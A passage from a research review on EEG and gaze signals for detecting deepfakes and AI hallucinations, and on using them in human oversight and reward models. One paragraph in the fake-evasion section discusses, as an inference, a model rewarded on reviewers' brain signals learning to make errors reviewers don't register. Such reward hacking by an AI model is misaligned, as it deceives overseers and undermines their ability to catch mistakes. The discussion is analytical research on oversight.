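Swapping the answers measures how well people distinguish two kinds of face, but the people in these experiments did not know to swap them. This is a failure of report, and a person who is right 47% of the time is no help in finding fakes, however much information the wrong answers contain. A classifier trained with correct labels avoids this problem because it learns which kind of face is which.

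The headlines are right that people's answers can mislead, but the cause may be that they misunderstand what the difference means. If so, feedback might correct this without electrodes. The five-minute training by Gray and colleagues removed most of the reversal in ordinary viewers, but they still could not pick out the synthetic faces. Reversing everyone's answers would not work either, because viewers of Adobe Firefly faces had a d′ of 0.85 and would then be wrong most of the time.

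Swapped labels might also explain why, in Milan, the brain difference was larger for men's faces even though judges recognised fewer of the synthetic men (29%, against 37% of the synthetic women). Overall, the judges called 38% of real photographs artificial. If that rate was the same for both sexes, their d′ was −0.25 for men and −0.03 for women. They would then have distinguished synthetic from real faces better for men than for women, but with the labels the wrong way round, which would match the larger brain difference for men. The judges' results for real photographs of each sex would show whether this is right.

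### What scalp electrodes can miss

The brain may hold the information even when there is no indirect task advantage. People's answers come from their brains, so their brains must hold at least the information in those answers. When Yang and colleagues' listeners performed above chance and the decoder did not, the decoder had missed information that the listeners' brains held.

A small group of cells could respond strongly to cloned speech without producing a measurable change at any electrode on the scalp, because currents that flow in opposite directions in nearby parts of the cortex largely cancel out there. Recordings from inside the brain, which surgeons sometimes make in people with epilepsy, would lose much less of the signal.

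An indirect advantage on this test would show that a recording contains information missing from people's answers, but it wouldn't prove that the extra knowledge was unconscious. Failing to find an advantage would leave the question open. Meyen and colleagues note that people usually have some sense of how sure they are, which a forced choice between two answers doesn't record. A listener who thinks "probably human, but something is odd" and one who thinks "definitely human" press the same key. If the EEG distinguished these two listeners, it would outperform the key press, but they could have reported the same difference on a confidence scale. Street and Vadillo similarly argue that researchers should rule out conscious explanations before proposing a hidden ability.

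### Selecting the fakes that people missed

Even if the voice and face experiments had compared brain responses to fakes that people accepted as real with responses to genuine items they also accepted, a difference alone would not show a separate, unconscious detector.

Suppose a listener has a d′ of 1 and no bias. The evidence that a voice is AI averages 0 for real voices and 1 for clones, with a standard deviation of 1 for each, and the listener answers "AI" whenever the evidence exceeds 0.5. Among the voices the listener accepts as human, the evidence averages −0.51 for real voices and −0.14 for clones. A brain measure that followed this evidence would therefore differ between accepted clones and accepted real voices, even though the listener used the same evidence to answer. Comparing voices accepted with equal confidence would remove most of this difference.

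Researchers who study hidden stimuli have long argued about this kind of selection. Many of them analyse only the trials on which people say they saw nothing, or only the people who score near chance. They do this because a stimulus that one person cannot see may be obvious to another, so a whole group rarely performs at chance. Stockart and colleagues (2024) accept the practice in their guidelines, as a compromise between a majority in favour and a minority strongly against. Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer (2024), in *Functional dissociations versus post-hoc selection*, reply that researchers should abandon it, because the selected trials may come from people who can distinguish the stimuli quite well.

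Selecting people by their scores creates a further problem, regression to the mean. Imagine 100 listeners who all have a true d′ of 0.4, tested with so few voices that each measured score has a standard error of 0.4. About 16 of them will score zero or below by bad luck, with an average of −0.2. If a researcher keeps only these 16 as "unaware" and finds a brain response, the response will look like hidden knowledge. But on a second test, the same 16 would average 0.4. Five of the 15 priming studies that Meyen and colleagues reanalysed had excluded people who scored well, and some of the largest apparent indirect advantages came from these five.

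The standard for "chance" can also be lenient. Schmidt describes an experiment in which each person saw pictures at several levels of contrast, and the researchers kept the highest level at which that person's score did not differ significantly from chance. With the number of trials used, scores of 61 to 65% correct could count as chance.

### Varying the stimulus instead

Schmidt and colleagues recommend changing the stimulus in steps and tracking how the direct and indirect measures change together. They describe four patterns that would suggest that the two measures depend on different information:

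- In a simple dissociation, the indirect measure shows an effect while the direct one is at zero.
- In an invariance dissociation, one measure changes while the other stays constant, at zero or any other value.
- In a sensitivity dissociation, one measure is clearly larger than the other on the same scale. An indirect task advantage is one example.
- In a double dissociation, one measure rises while the other falls.

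The first two share a weakness. A flat direct score is convincing only if the task captures every kind of information the person could use and is precise enough to register any change. The Sydney experiment came close to an invariance dissociation, because turning the realistic fakes upside down made the classifier fail but hardly affected the judges. However, the two measures came from different people.

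Schmidt and colleagues prefer double dissociations, in which two measures change in opposite directions, because they need fewer assumptions. They have found them in experiments with masked shapes, where lengthening the delay between a shape and the mask that follows can make the shape harder to identify while increasing the shape's effect on reaction times. A deepfake study could look for the same pattern using voice clones at five levels of quality. If listeners' d′ fell as the clones improved while the EEG difference grew, the information behind their answers could not easily explain the EEG difference.

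Even this pattern depends on weak monotonicity, which is roughly the assumption that more information never makes performance worse. In *Better evidence for unconscious priming*, Meyen and Franz propose looking for both a double dissociation and an indirect task advantage, because the advantage can replace this assumption.

Their proposal matters especially for synthetic faces, where the assumption is probably false. When viewers take the signs of a synthetic face as signs of a real one, a more noticeable difference pushes their d′ further below zero. If a generator made its faces more typical, the difference could become more noticeable, which would both lower viewers' scores and increase the brain difference. Researchers could avoid this confusion with a task that doesn't require viewers to label faces as real or synthetic, such as showing two photographs and one synthetic face and asking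 which is the odd one out. Viewers who noticed the difference would then score above chance even if they thought the synthetic face was the only real one.

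## When do implicit signals fail, and can they be gamed?

A measure that separates real from synthetic items better than people's own answers is still unreliable if it responds to something other than how the items were made. Some experiments suggest that brain responses depend partly on what viewers believe about an item. Others show that ordinary features of a face, such as its attractiveness, change the same ERP components that differ between photographed and synthetic faces.

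### Labels and suspicions

In *Deepfake smiles matter less*, 30 people in Berlin rated the expressions of 180 faces, all photographs of real people. The researchers had shown participants a video about GANs and told them that some of the faces were artificial. Each face appeared after the word "REAL" or "FAKE", and across the group it followed each word equally often, so any difference in ratings between the two labels had to come from what participants believed.

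People rated smiles as slightly less positive under the "FAKE" label (73.1 against 75.0 on a scale from 1 to 101) and took about 77 milliseconds longer to rate them. The label did not significantly change ratings of angry or neutral faces. The table shows how the brain's response to smiling faces differed from its response to neutral ones. The team take one component of that response, the early posterior negativity, as a sign of reflexive emotional processing.

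| Component | Smiling minus neutral, "REAL" label | Smiling minus neutral, "FAKE" label |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | −0.51 µV (p = .037) | −0.40 µV (p = .077) |
| N170 | −0.49 µV (p = .006) | −0.16 µV (p = .323) |
| Early posterior negativity | −0.54 µV (p < .001) | −0.28 µV (p = .066) |
| Late positivity | 0.42 µV (p = .068) | 0.53 µV (p = .006) |

The first three components responded significantly to smiles only under the "REAL" label, and the researchers conclude that believing a smile is fake dampens its impact. But, as in Yang's training experiment, a significant response in only one condition does not show that the two conditions differ, and here the direct test of that difference was not significant for any component. The largest change, 0.33 microvolts in the N170, is only about 1.5 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.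 Belief did affect the ratings, but there is only weak evidence that it affected the brain responses.

The label also had no significant effect on the average size of any component, although the team had predicted smaller responses to faces labelled "FAKE". They designed the experiment to detect a difference of 0.3 microvolts in the early posterior negativity. The Milan team's differences between photographs and synthetic faces were 0.5 to 0.6 microvolts in other components, so a mild suspicion probably can't account for them. But a suspicion that viewers form themselves might have a stronger effect than a label.

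Huang, Bridge and colleagues (2011) varied belief and authorship separately. They used fMRI to scan people looking at portraits by Rembrandt and portraits that experts no longer accept as his. For each portrait, they told some participants that it was authentic and told others the opposite, that it was a copy. According to Oxford University (2011), 14 people took part.

The word "copy" produced more activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, and in the right precuneus, towards the back, whether or not the portrait was genuine. *Revealing Rembrandt* (Parker, 2014) adds that participants described searching for reasons why the painting might not be authentic. The frontopolar response may reflect this search.

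The team also looked for a response to actual authorship, which participants could not identify, and found only a slight difference in the visual cortex, mostly between its left and right sides. Parker, a team member, attributes this difference to simple visual properties, such as the portraits' symmetry. An experiment with 14 people could easily miss a weak response to authorship, but the clear effects depended on the label.

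Arisoy and colleagues nevertheless cite this experiment as evidence that brains respond differently to genuine and forged Rembrandts when viewers cannot tell them apart. They expected a hidden response to deepfake videos partly because of the experiment, so their null result is less surprising than they suggest.

People can also become suspicious without any label. In *Avatars versus the people*, some participants who saw only real photographs doubted that the faces were authentic. Arisoy's viewers looked longer at clips they rejected, whether fake or genuine. A measure of suspicion would flag genuine items that people distrust and miss the fakes they trust, which are the ones they most need help detecting.

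### Attractive faces and odd-sounding voices

Proverbio and Dosaikina found that people rated the synthetic faces as more attractive and more familiar than the photographs. Attractiveness alone could produce much of the brain difference they recorded. *Tracking cortical representations of facial attractiveness using time-resolved representational similarity analysis* found that EEG patterns begin to reflect the attractiveness of a face 150 to 200 milliseconds after it appears, about when the Sydney and Milan teams found a response to synthetic faces. The N170 was also larger for less attractive faces.

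*A beautiful face is good when we're judged by others* found an effect in the same direction, with an N170 about 0.49 microvolts larger for less attractive faces. In Milan, it was 0.49 microvolts larger for photographs than for synthetic faces. The exact match is a coincidence because the two teams measured the component differently, but the first result shows that attractiveness can produce an effect of that size. In *Beauty Matters*, attractive faces also produced a larger late positivity, as synthetic faces did in Milan.

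One experiment seems to contradict this pattern. Shang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible and Visible Processing of Facial Attractiveness in Implicit Tasks*, had 47 students judge the gender of 120 faces and found a larger N170 for attractive ones. But they measured it at the top of the head, whereas the Milan team measured it low on the back of the head, and the same brain activity can produce voltages of opposite sign in the two places.

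Shang and colleagues also showed each face to one eye while flickering patterns in the other eye kept participants from consciously seeing it. Attractive faces still produced a larger P1, so the brain may respond to features of an unseen face that have nothing to do with whether it is real. However, the test they used to set the contrast of the faces was lenient, because a participant could be right on 13 of 20 trials and still count as not seeing them.

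The underlying cause may be distinctiveness. According to *The light-makeup advantage in facial processing*, Wiese and colleagues found in 2014 that attractive and unattractive faces produced a very similar N170 when matched for distinctiveness. That would fit StyleGAN's faces, which tend to be closer to the average than photographed faces. The N170 also varies with age and expression. *Differential effects of face-realism and emotion on event-related brain potentials* describes larger responses to babies' faces than to adults', and to angry, fearful and happy faces than to neutral ones. Two sets of real pictures could therefore produce different brain responses if one contained more smiles.

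Sound quality could also explain the auditory cortex response to converted voices in the experiment by Roswandowitz and colleagues, since those voices differed measurably from the originals. A real voice that is hoarse or recorded on a bad microphone might produce the same response, but the experiment did not test this.

The following controls would help to separate these explanations from a response to synthetic origin:

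| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Suspicion | Show the same items under both labels, and compare real with synthetic items that carry the same label |
| Attractiveness, familiarity or typicality | Have the same viewers rate every item, include unusual synthetic faces and very typical photographs, and compare items with equal ratings |
| Image or sound quality | Add real items of poor quality, and process real recordings with the same software that produced the synthetic ones |
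| Content | Use the same words, expressions and scenes in both versions |

No set of controls can completely separate the effect of a picture's origin from the effect of its appearance, because a viewer's brain can only tell how a picture was made from how it looks. Detecting a synthetic item therefore means responding to some visible or audible trace. Any trace that is common in synthetic items and rare in real ones would be useful, even excessive beauty, but only while generators keep leaving it.

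### New generators

No brain-signal classifier described so far has been tested on output from a generator that was absent from its training data. Moshel and colleagues tested theirs on new faces, but these came from the same version of StyleGAN as the training faces. Yang's and Zhu's teams each used one model's output. Each study's results therefore show how brains respond to one generator's output at one time.

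Brain signals might generalise better than detection software. A program trained on one generator's fakes may learn flaws peculiar to that generator, while a viewer's brain has learned from a lifetime of real faces and might respond to any departure from them. In *dEEG-fake*, Brama, Nierula and colleagues propose using viewers' EEG partly because software detectors often lose accuracy when they meet varied manipulation methods. Their poster cites preliminary EEG work on this approach. But their planned experiment uses only GAN-made faces, so it can't show whether the brain's response extends to other kinds of generator.

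StyleGAN's faces tend to be more typical than photographed faces, but viewers in the experiment by Ivory and colleagues found Adobe Firefly's faces slightly less typical. A classifier that relied on typicality could therefore rate one generator's faces as more likely to be real than actual photographs.

As an invented example, suppose a brain measure rises with how typical a face looks. Photographs average 0 on this measure, an older GAN's faces average 1 and a newer model's faces average −0.2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off of 0.5 would flag 69% of the GAN's faces and 31% of the photographs, but only 24% of the newer model's faces. If photographs and the newer model's faces were equally common, a flagged face would be more likely to be real than synthetic. Researchers could test for this failure by recording one group of people as they view faces from several generators,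 then training a classifier on all but one generator and testing it on the one left out, repeating this for each generator.

Better generators might also shrink the signal without reversing it. In the Sydney study, the classifier could pick out the more realistic fakes for a much shorter time than the less realistic ones. Both sets came from a generator that is now several versions old.

### Compression, attention and fatigue

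Outside the laboratory, people mostly see and hear media that a phone network or website has compressed. None of the experiments described above compared brain responses to the same items before and after compression, so we can only infer its effects, which probably depend on the cue. A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 Hz, which would remove any difference between human and cloned voices above that range. The loudness fluctuations that distinguished Yang's human speakers from their clones are slow, at 5 to 12 per second, and should largely survive. Image compression discards fine texture and adds flaws of its own, which could both hide signs of a fake and make genuine pictures look suspicious.

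A demanding second task might also weaken the signal. In Sydney and Milan, viewers' brains responded differently to real and synthetic faces even while they watched for a coloured target, but those tasks were easy and kept people looking at the screen. Someone reading messages while half-listening to a call has less attention to spare, and none of these experiments varied that. The Berlin team had to replace two participants who could not reliably recall whether the last face had been labelled "REAL" or "FAKE", even though they had little to do but watch.

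Experiments are short compared with a working day. The Milan recordings took about 45 minutes, and Arisoy's participants watched clips for 25 to 30 minutes. *Emotional responses to art in situ and on screen* describes "museum fatigue", in which visitors become less engaged as they work through a large set of artworks, even though they chose to look at them. Fatigue could weaken the response to fakes. It also changes the EEG generally, so a classifier trained on recordings from a rested viewer may misclassify recordings from a tired one. Either problem could develop gradually, without anyone noticing.

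Repeated exposure could also change the response. In a memory test by Sulimani and colleagues, people were better at recognising AI faces they had seen before than real ones. If part of the brain's response to synthetic faces reflects familiarity, that part might grow faster with repetition for synthetic faces than for photographs. The response might also fade, as responses to repeated pictures often do. The Sydney team showed each picture 20 times at the slower speed, so they could check for either change by comparing the classifier's accuracy on early and late showings.

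Exposure may also matter over years. *Avatars versus the people* suggests that people may become less likely to notice digital faces as these become a normal part of life. This is speculation, but it follows from the idea that the brain judges faces against those it has already seen, so someone who grows up seeing synthetic faces may have a different idea of an ordinary face.

### Different people and different days

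People vary a good deal in explicit detection. In Ivory's experiment, d′ for faces averaged 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.64 between people. Some of that spread is chance, because each person judged only 40 faces. Without the chance variation, the standard deviation would be roughly 0.5, so about two-thirds of people would have a d′ between 0.35 and 1.35. Most of the brain experiments were too small to estimate how much implicit signals vary between people.

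Some people's EEG recordings are unusable. Arisoy and colleagues discarded those of 4 of 24 participants because they were too noisy. The Milan team discarded 4 of 30, and the Berlin team replaced 4 of their first 37 participants because of blinking or other interference. In total, the three studies excluded 12 of 91 people (13%), even though researchers fitted the electrodes in quiet laboratories.

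Even good recordings differ between people because their skulls and the folds of their cortex differ, so a classifier trained on one person may do poorly on another. *SENSA* (2026), a model that predicts a person's EEG response to a picture, illustrates the work needed to adjust for this. The researchers adapted it to each new person using recordings of that person looking at 400 images. To test whether its predictions could help a decoder identify which of 200 pictures someone was looking at, they averaged the person's real EEG over 80 showings of each picture.

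If a single showing separates real from synthetic faces with a d′ of 0.1 (52% correct), averaging over 80 showings would raise d′ to about 0.9 (67% correct). This assumes that the noise differs each time and the response stays the same size, though the response may well change before the eightieth showing.

A person's recordings also change from day to day, as electrodes sit in slightly different places and alertness varies. None of the deepfake experiments described above reports training a classifier on one day and testing it on another. Even within a single session, Salehi's classifier did far worse on later recordings, although drift explains only part of the drop. A device for daily use would probably need regular recalibration with items whose origin is known, including current fakes.

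### Fakes that produce no signal

All these failures could happen without anyone intending them. But if a platform or employer used an implicit signal as a filter, people who wanted to deceive would have a reason to use fakes that did not trigger it. Suppose a measure flags 60% of fakes in a test. Its success rate after release could be much lower, because the fakes in circulation would increasingly resemble the 40% it missed. This argument applies to any filter that an opponent can learn about, including detection software. No experiment described above has tested it on brain signals. Arisoy and colleagues, among others, have proposed screening fakes against viewers' judgments and bodily responses to assess how well people are defended.

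This threat is currently limited. Arisoy and colleagues accept that a fake succeeds against an unaided viewer as soon as the viewer believes it, whatever happens in the viewer's brain. Deceivers therefore gain nothing by avoiding implicit signals until someone uses those signals as a defence. The signals are also so weak that whether a fake produces a response on a given occasion is almost entirely due to noise. This makes the signals nearly as hard to evade deliberately as they are to use. A signal strong enough to make a good filter would be easier to evade.

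Ordinary improvements in realism could have the same effect, even if no one intends to deceive. Brama and colleagues, who work on virtual humans for immersive media, hope that EEG can help make generated images more convincing to viewers and also improve deepfake detection. These aims conflict, because if viewers' brains respond to a generated image as they would to a real one, an EEG-based detector can't tell the two apart.

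The same pressure applies to cues that people use consciously. In Ivory's experiment, people who said they relied more on the breaths between words judged voices more accurately, and people who said they relied more on the smoothness of skin judged faces more accurately. A company that adds natural breathing to make its audiobooks more pleasant will also remove a useful sign of a cloned voice, and any brain response that depended on it.

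A similar problem could arise in training AI systems. If a developer rewarded a model for answers that produced no sign of error detection in reviewers' brain activity, the model could earn the reward either by making fewer errors or by making errors that reviewers don't register. In Zhu's experiment, hallucinations that readers missed produced no detectable EEG response, so this kind of reward could not have distinguished them from accurate statements. The risk is an inference, since none of the studies described above trained a model this way.

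### Reviewers who alter their own responses

The person wearing the sensors could also deliberately distort the signal, even if the response being measured is normally involuntary. Polygraph examiners, who record breathing, blood pressure and skin conductance while a suspect answers questions, have faced this problem for decades. In 2003 the US National Research Council concluded that people can alter all the bodily responses a polygraph measures, by physical or mental means, and that this is a potentially serious threat to the test.

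Unlike a suspect, who knows which questions matter, a reviewer who can't tell which items are fake can't deliberately change their responses to the fakes alone. They could only raise or dampen their responses in general, which would make the recordings less informative without hiding any particular item. The greater risk comes from someone who already knows an item is fake and wants it to pass.

People can move their eyes voluntarily, so gaze offers little protection against a dishonest reviewer. A brain response that begins within a fifth of a second is probably harder to produce or suppress on purpose, though attention affects even these early responses. No participants in the experiments on synthetic media were asked to hide or imitate a response, so it is unknown how far the polygraph findings apply to these measures.

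Honest reviewers might also change their responses without meaning to. A warning that their brain had reacted to an item would work much like the word "copy" in Huang's experiment. They would start looking for something wrong, and the next recording would partly measure their response to the warning.

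## Could implicit signals improve human review of AI outputs?

Implicit signals could help where reviewers notice the problems they are looking for, but there is little evidence that these signals reveal problems reviewers miss. Brain signals have helped people sort images quickly, settled tied votes in simulated teams and supplied rewards for training simulated robots. Gaze data have slightly improved predictions of which AI answers people prefer. In most of these cases, the signal followed something the person had noticed, and sometimes a simpler measure, such as a confidence rating, worked better.

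### Alarms, labels and second looks

Carlson suggested EEG helmets for security staff, which would use their brain signals to warn of possible fakes in real time. The same University of Sydney announcement said that if researchers learned how the brain spots fakes, they could write software to flag deepfakes on social networks, and nobody would have to wear electrodes. It cautioned that the research may never lead to a foolproof method.

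It also compared 54% accuracy for brain activity with 37% for people's own answers. The 37% seems to be a misreading, because it matches the share of realistic fakes that the Sydney judges accepted as real, not the share they identified as fake. The comparison therefore doesn't show that brain activity was more accurate.

Gupta and colleagues proposed using viewers' gaze and EEG as extra labels for training detection software. They argue that gaze will become more useful as forgers start to alter clothing, backgrounds and lighting, because software that examines only the face would miss these changes. But their best use of gaze made it an input to the detector, so someone would have to watch each new clip before the software could assess it. The team also rejected 2,456 of 3,885 EEG recordings (63%) as too noisy.

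Zhu and colleagues suggest decoding a reader's EEG as they read AI-written text, so that an interface could warn about a possible hallucination or adjust the AI's answer. An employer could also use the signal afterwards to choose which items to review again. When readers had caught the error, a classifier trained on other people's EEG distinguished hallucinated sentences from accurate ones with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.98, so a device might not need calibrating for each reader. But the classifier failed on errors that readers had missed.

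Missed errors matter most for human oversight, in which people check what an AI system produces or does and can reject or correct it. These reviewers already know that AI produced the work, so a brain response to its synthetic origin would not help them. That response would occur for every item, accurate or not, and reviewers need to find mistakes or signs that the model is hiding something. Most of the evidence on voices, faces and videos therefore doesn't address this task. None of the experiments described so far recorded people reviewing the work of an AI system that was trying to deceive them.

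### What a 52% signal would add

The illustrative calculations below don't come from any of the papers. They use the Sydney classifier's peak accuracy of 52.1% for realistic fake faces, which is a d′ of 0.105. They also use the unrounded d′ of Yang's listeners before training, 0.383, which would make an unbiased person right 57.6% of the time. Faces and voices are different tasks, but these are reasonable values for a weak brain signal and a weak human judgment.

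Suppose a device uses only the brain signal to flag items in a set of 1,000, of which 100 are fake. It would flag about 52 of the fakes and 431 of the 900 genuine items. Only 10.8% of the flagged items would be fake, compared with 10% of the whole set.

A stricter cut-off hardly helps. If reviewers could recheck only 100 items, the 100 with the strongest brain signal would include about 12 fakes, compared with 10 in a random 100 and about 17 in the 100 that the first reviewer found most suspicious.

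The signal might still add something to the reviewer's own judgment. If the two make independent errors, the best combination has a sensitivity of

d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²) = √(0.383² + 0.105²) ≈ 0.397

This raises accuracy from 57.6% to 57.9%, or about three more correct answers per 1,000 items. The gain requires the reviewer to rate each item on a scale. If the reviewer only answered yes or no, the brain signal would be strong enough to justify reversing the answer about once in 500 items.

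Averaging many readings of the same item helps more. If the errors are independent, averaging n readings multiplies d′ by √n. Reaching 90% accuracy requires a d′ of 2.56.

| Source | d′ | Accuracy from one reading | Independent readings needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain signal | 0.105 | 52.1% | about 590 |
| Person's judgment | 0.383 | 57.6% | about 45 |
| Both together | 0.397 | 57.9% | about 42 of each |

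In practice, the errors would not be independent. If a genuine photograph shows an unusually typical face, many people's brains may respond to it as they do to a synthetic one. Adding more people makes that misleading response clearer instead of averaging it away. If the errors in any two readings of an item have a correlation of ρ, then n readings give

d′ₙ = d′ √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

A correlation of only 0.1 would reduce the accuracy of 45 people's combined judgments from 90% to 71%, and adding more people could not raise it above 73%. With the same correlation, the 590 brain readings combined would be 57% accurate, and adding more readings would improve this very little.

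Combining a reviewer's judgment with that reviewer's own brain signal has the same problem. If the brain signal is only a noisier version of the evidence behind the judgment, it adds nothing. At these values of d′, the errors in the signal and the judgment would then have a correlation of about 0.27. Some correlation is likely, because both come from the same brain.

### Sorting images at high speed

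EEG is more useful when people are looking for something they can recognise at a glance. In image triage, an analyst watches two to ten pictures a second and looks for a target, such as a vehicle. Spotting one produces a P300 response, which a classifier uses to mark the picture for closer inspection. According to *The effect of target and non-target similarity on neural classification performance*, such systems have helped analysts find targets in large aerial photographs faster and more accurately than with standard searches.

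At ten pictures a second, several more have appeared by the time the analyst can press a button. The timing of the P300 indicates which picture caused it more precisely than the button press does. The EEG therefore saves time even though the analyst consciously saw the target.

The method depends on targets being rare. *Towards the automated localisation of targets in rapid image-sifting* states that a target share of around 10% is low enough to produce the P300. *Spectral Transfer Learning Using Information Geometry for a User-Independent Brain-Computer Interface* describes recordings from a US military research project that used one target clip for every nine non-target clips. The targets were people or vehicles, and participants pressed a button when they saw one, so these recordings don't test whether EEG can reveal targets that people miss.

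Viewers in the Sydney experiment also saw rapid streams, but they weren't looking for fakes. That may partly explain why the Sydney classifier performed weakly while image triage succeeded.

Triage might work on a large batch of AI-generated pictures in which a few have an obvious flaw, such as a hand with six fingers. It would work much less well for text and code, because a reader may need several sentences to recognise a mistake and there is no single moment at which to look for a response. More recent research, including *Group-member selection for RSVP-based collaborative brain-computer interfaces*, has turned to choosing which people's EEG to combine.

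### Error signals as rewards for robots

When someone sees a robot do something wrong, their EEG often shows an error-related potential, a response from the same family as the error-related negativity. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) defines these potentials as responses to errors that a person *perceives*. Earlier systems used them as a yes-or-no signal to correct the robot's movement or relabel its past actions. Many needed calibration for each user.

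In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used the strength of the signal to train a simulated robot arm by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and gradually favours those that earn rewards. The arm had to pick up a red can and place it at a goal without hitting objects such as a lemon and a cereal box. A classifier estimated the probability p that a stretch of EEG contained an error-related potential, and the arm received a reward of 1 − p, so an apparent error with p = 0.8 earned 0.2.

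Late in training, the arm completed the task 39% of the time with EEG rewards, 54% with detailed hand-designed rewards, and 0% with only a reward for finishing and penalties for collisions. Kim and colleagues describe the EEG and hand-designed rewards as giving comparable results. The EEG classifier was between 70% and 90% accurate for most people, far better than any classifier for realistic fake faces.

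However, nobody watched the simulated arm. The researchers replayed EEG recorded earlier from 12 people as they watched a real robot make mistakes. The simulation presumably used a rule to classify movements as errors and match them with suitable recordings. If so, the experiment shows that a robot can learn from a noisy error signal, but not that an observer's brain can supply that signal during a new task.

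A related experiment, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), suggests that weighting EEG feedback too heavily can worsen a robot's performance. The robot succeeded 22% of the time without the feedback, 37% with the best weighting and 14% with the heaviest. Success rates varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 32 to 45 percentage points), so the best weighting is uncertain.

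Researchers have started trying similar ideas with language models. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) uses EEG to estimate how satisfied someone is with a model's output, then adjusts the output without retraining the model. The method is intended for people with speech or motor impairments, for whom even a rough signal could be useful if typing is difficult.

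*Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) examines whether EEG classifiers for mental workload and agreement, developed in controlled tasks, can work during a spoken conversation with AI. A user's satisfaction or agreement does not show that an answer is correct, because the user may have missed a mistake in a fluent answer.

### Weighting votes by brain signals

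Groups usually make better decisions than individuals, though *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* notes that biased judgments or a dominant leader can reduce or cancel the advantage. In some group brain–computer interfaces, people still make the decision, but software uses their EEG to estimate whose answers are most reliable and gives those answers more weight. The software usually has a separate classifier for each person, according to *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making*.

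Some of these results favour implicit signals. *Cyborg groups enhance face recognition in crowded environments* describes earlier experiments in which people searched cluttered scenes shown for a quarter of a second. Confidence estimates based on EEG and response times were better than people's own confidence ratings at predicting whether their answers were correct. Weighting votes by these estimates also produced more accurate group decisions than a simple majority. But because the estimates combined EEG with response times, which can be recorded without electrodes, the comparison with confidence ratings doesn't show how much the EEG contributed.

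In *Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) found that confidence ratings did better than EEG. Twenty-three people saw a simulated landscape from a drone's viewpoint and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each marked object was a target. They were right 94% of the time in daylight and 78% in dim light.

In dim light, a classifier trained on other participants' EEG labelled 65% of correct answers as correct and 46% of wrong answers as wrong, a d′ of about 0.29. The team tested its overall accuracy, 61%, against a chance level of 50%. But 78% of the answers were correct, so labelling every answer "correct" would have been 78% accurate.

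The team then combined the recorded answers into simulated groups and looked at trials where the vote was tied or nearly tied. In dim light, weighting votes by EEG gave the correct answer on 57% of these trials in groups of two and 88% in groups of 16. Weighting by stated confidence reached 99.4% in groups of 16. In daylight, the EEG classifier had too few mistakes to train on, and using it lowered accuracy on these trials to about 10% in groups of eight.

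The 88% is surprisingly high. If each person's EEG had independent errors, a signal that correctly breaks 57% of ties between two people should correctly break about 70% in groups of 16. Large groups probably tied on only a few objects, so the result may depend on peculiarities of those objects. People also disagreed more about targets than about other objects, so it would be useful to compare the EEG signal with a rule that always breaks ties in favour of "target".

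Baker and colleagues argue that EEG has an advantage over confidence ratings because it is available before a person answers rather than after. But the EEG they used ended 100 milliseconds before each button press, and a live system can't identify that moment until the person has pressed the button. An earlier signal could matter for someone controlling a drone, but a reviewer of AI outputs usually has time to give an answer and a confidence rating.

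### Gaze and reward models

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people will prefer. It learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. If it gives two answers scores of r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

For example, scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give a P of 73%. The scores can guide the language model's training, so anything that improves them could improve the model's answers.

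In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) added predicted eye-tracking features to reward models based on the language models Llama 3 and Mistral. Software estimated from the text alone how long people would look at each word, and the experiments did not record anyone's eye movements. With Llama 3, accuracy at predicting the preferred answer rose from 65.5% to as much as 71.5% on one set of conversations, and from 53.3% to as much as 62.4% on another. The gaze predictions may have helped the reward models learn from only about 6,000 training examples, but they contain no information about how any particular reader reacted.

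The same research group then tracked the eyes of 24 real readers as they read pairs of AI answers and chose the better one (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025, *OASST-ETC Dataset*). Readers spent slightly longer per word on the answers they rejected, by about 0.2 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, picking the answer with the shorter reading time per word would match the reader's choice for about 58% of pairs.

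The "rejected" labels come from ratings in the original collection of answers, so this gaze difference partly reflects other people's preferences. When the researchers repeated the analysis with software-predicted gaze, the difference was smaller. It was no longer significant for the answers on which all three readers had agreed.

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) studied 59 online workers as they questioned language models about topics they had chosen. The researchers used webcams to estimate where the workers were looking and recorded their mouse movements through the website. Reward models that used only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time. Accuracy was 64% with mouse and gaze features, 63% with mouse features alone and 61% with gaze features alone.

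The 64% accuracy is probably too high, because the team chose the 50 most useful features from all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. Using all the features avoids this problem and gave an accuracy of 61%.

Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and had another model score the answers from 1 to 10. Training with text-based predictions improved the average score by 0.12 points, and mouse-based predictions improved it by 0.35. Adding gaze reduced the improvement to 0.19, perhaps because the reward model had learned chance patterns in the noisy webcam data. The workers' stated preferences improved the score by only 0.11, but they were used with a different training method, so this isn't a fair comparison between implicit and explicit feedback.

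The relationship between reading time and preference also differed between the two experiments. Chang's workers tended to spend more time on answers they liked, while the laboratory readers spent longer on each word of rejected answers. People may read more of an answer that interests them but slow down over confusing words. A reward model that learned one of these patterns could fail if users read under different conditions.

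For oversight, a larger problem is that these systems predict preference rather than accuracy. Chang and colleagues offered topics that people had probably heard of but didn't know well. They note that the answers usually had no errors obvious to such readers. If a reader likes a fluent answer and misses a mistake in it, the mouse and gaze data may raise the answer's score.

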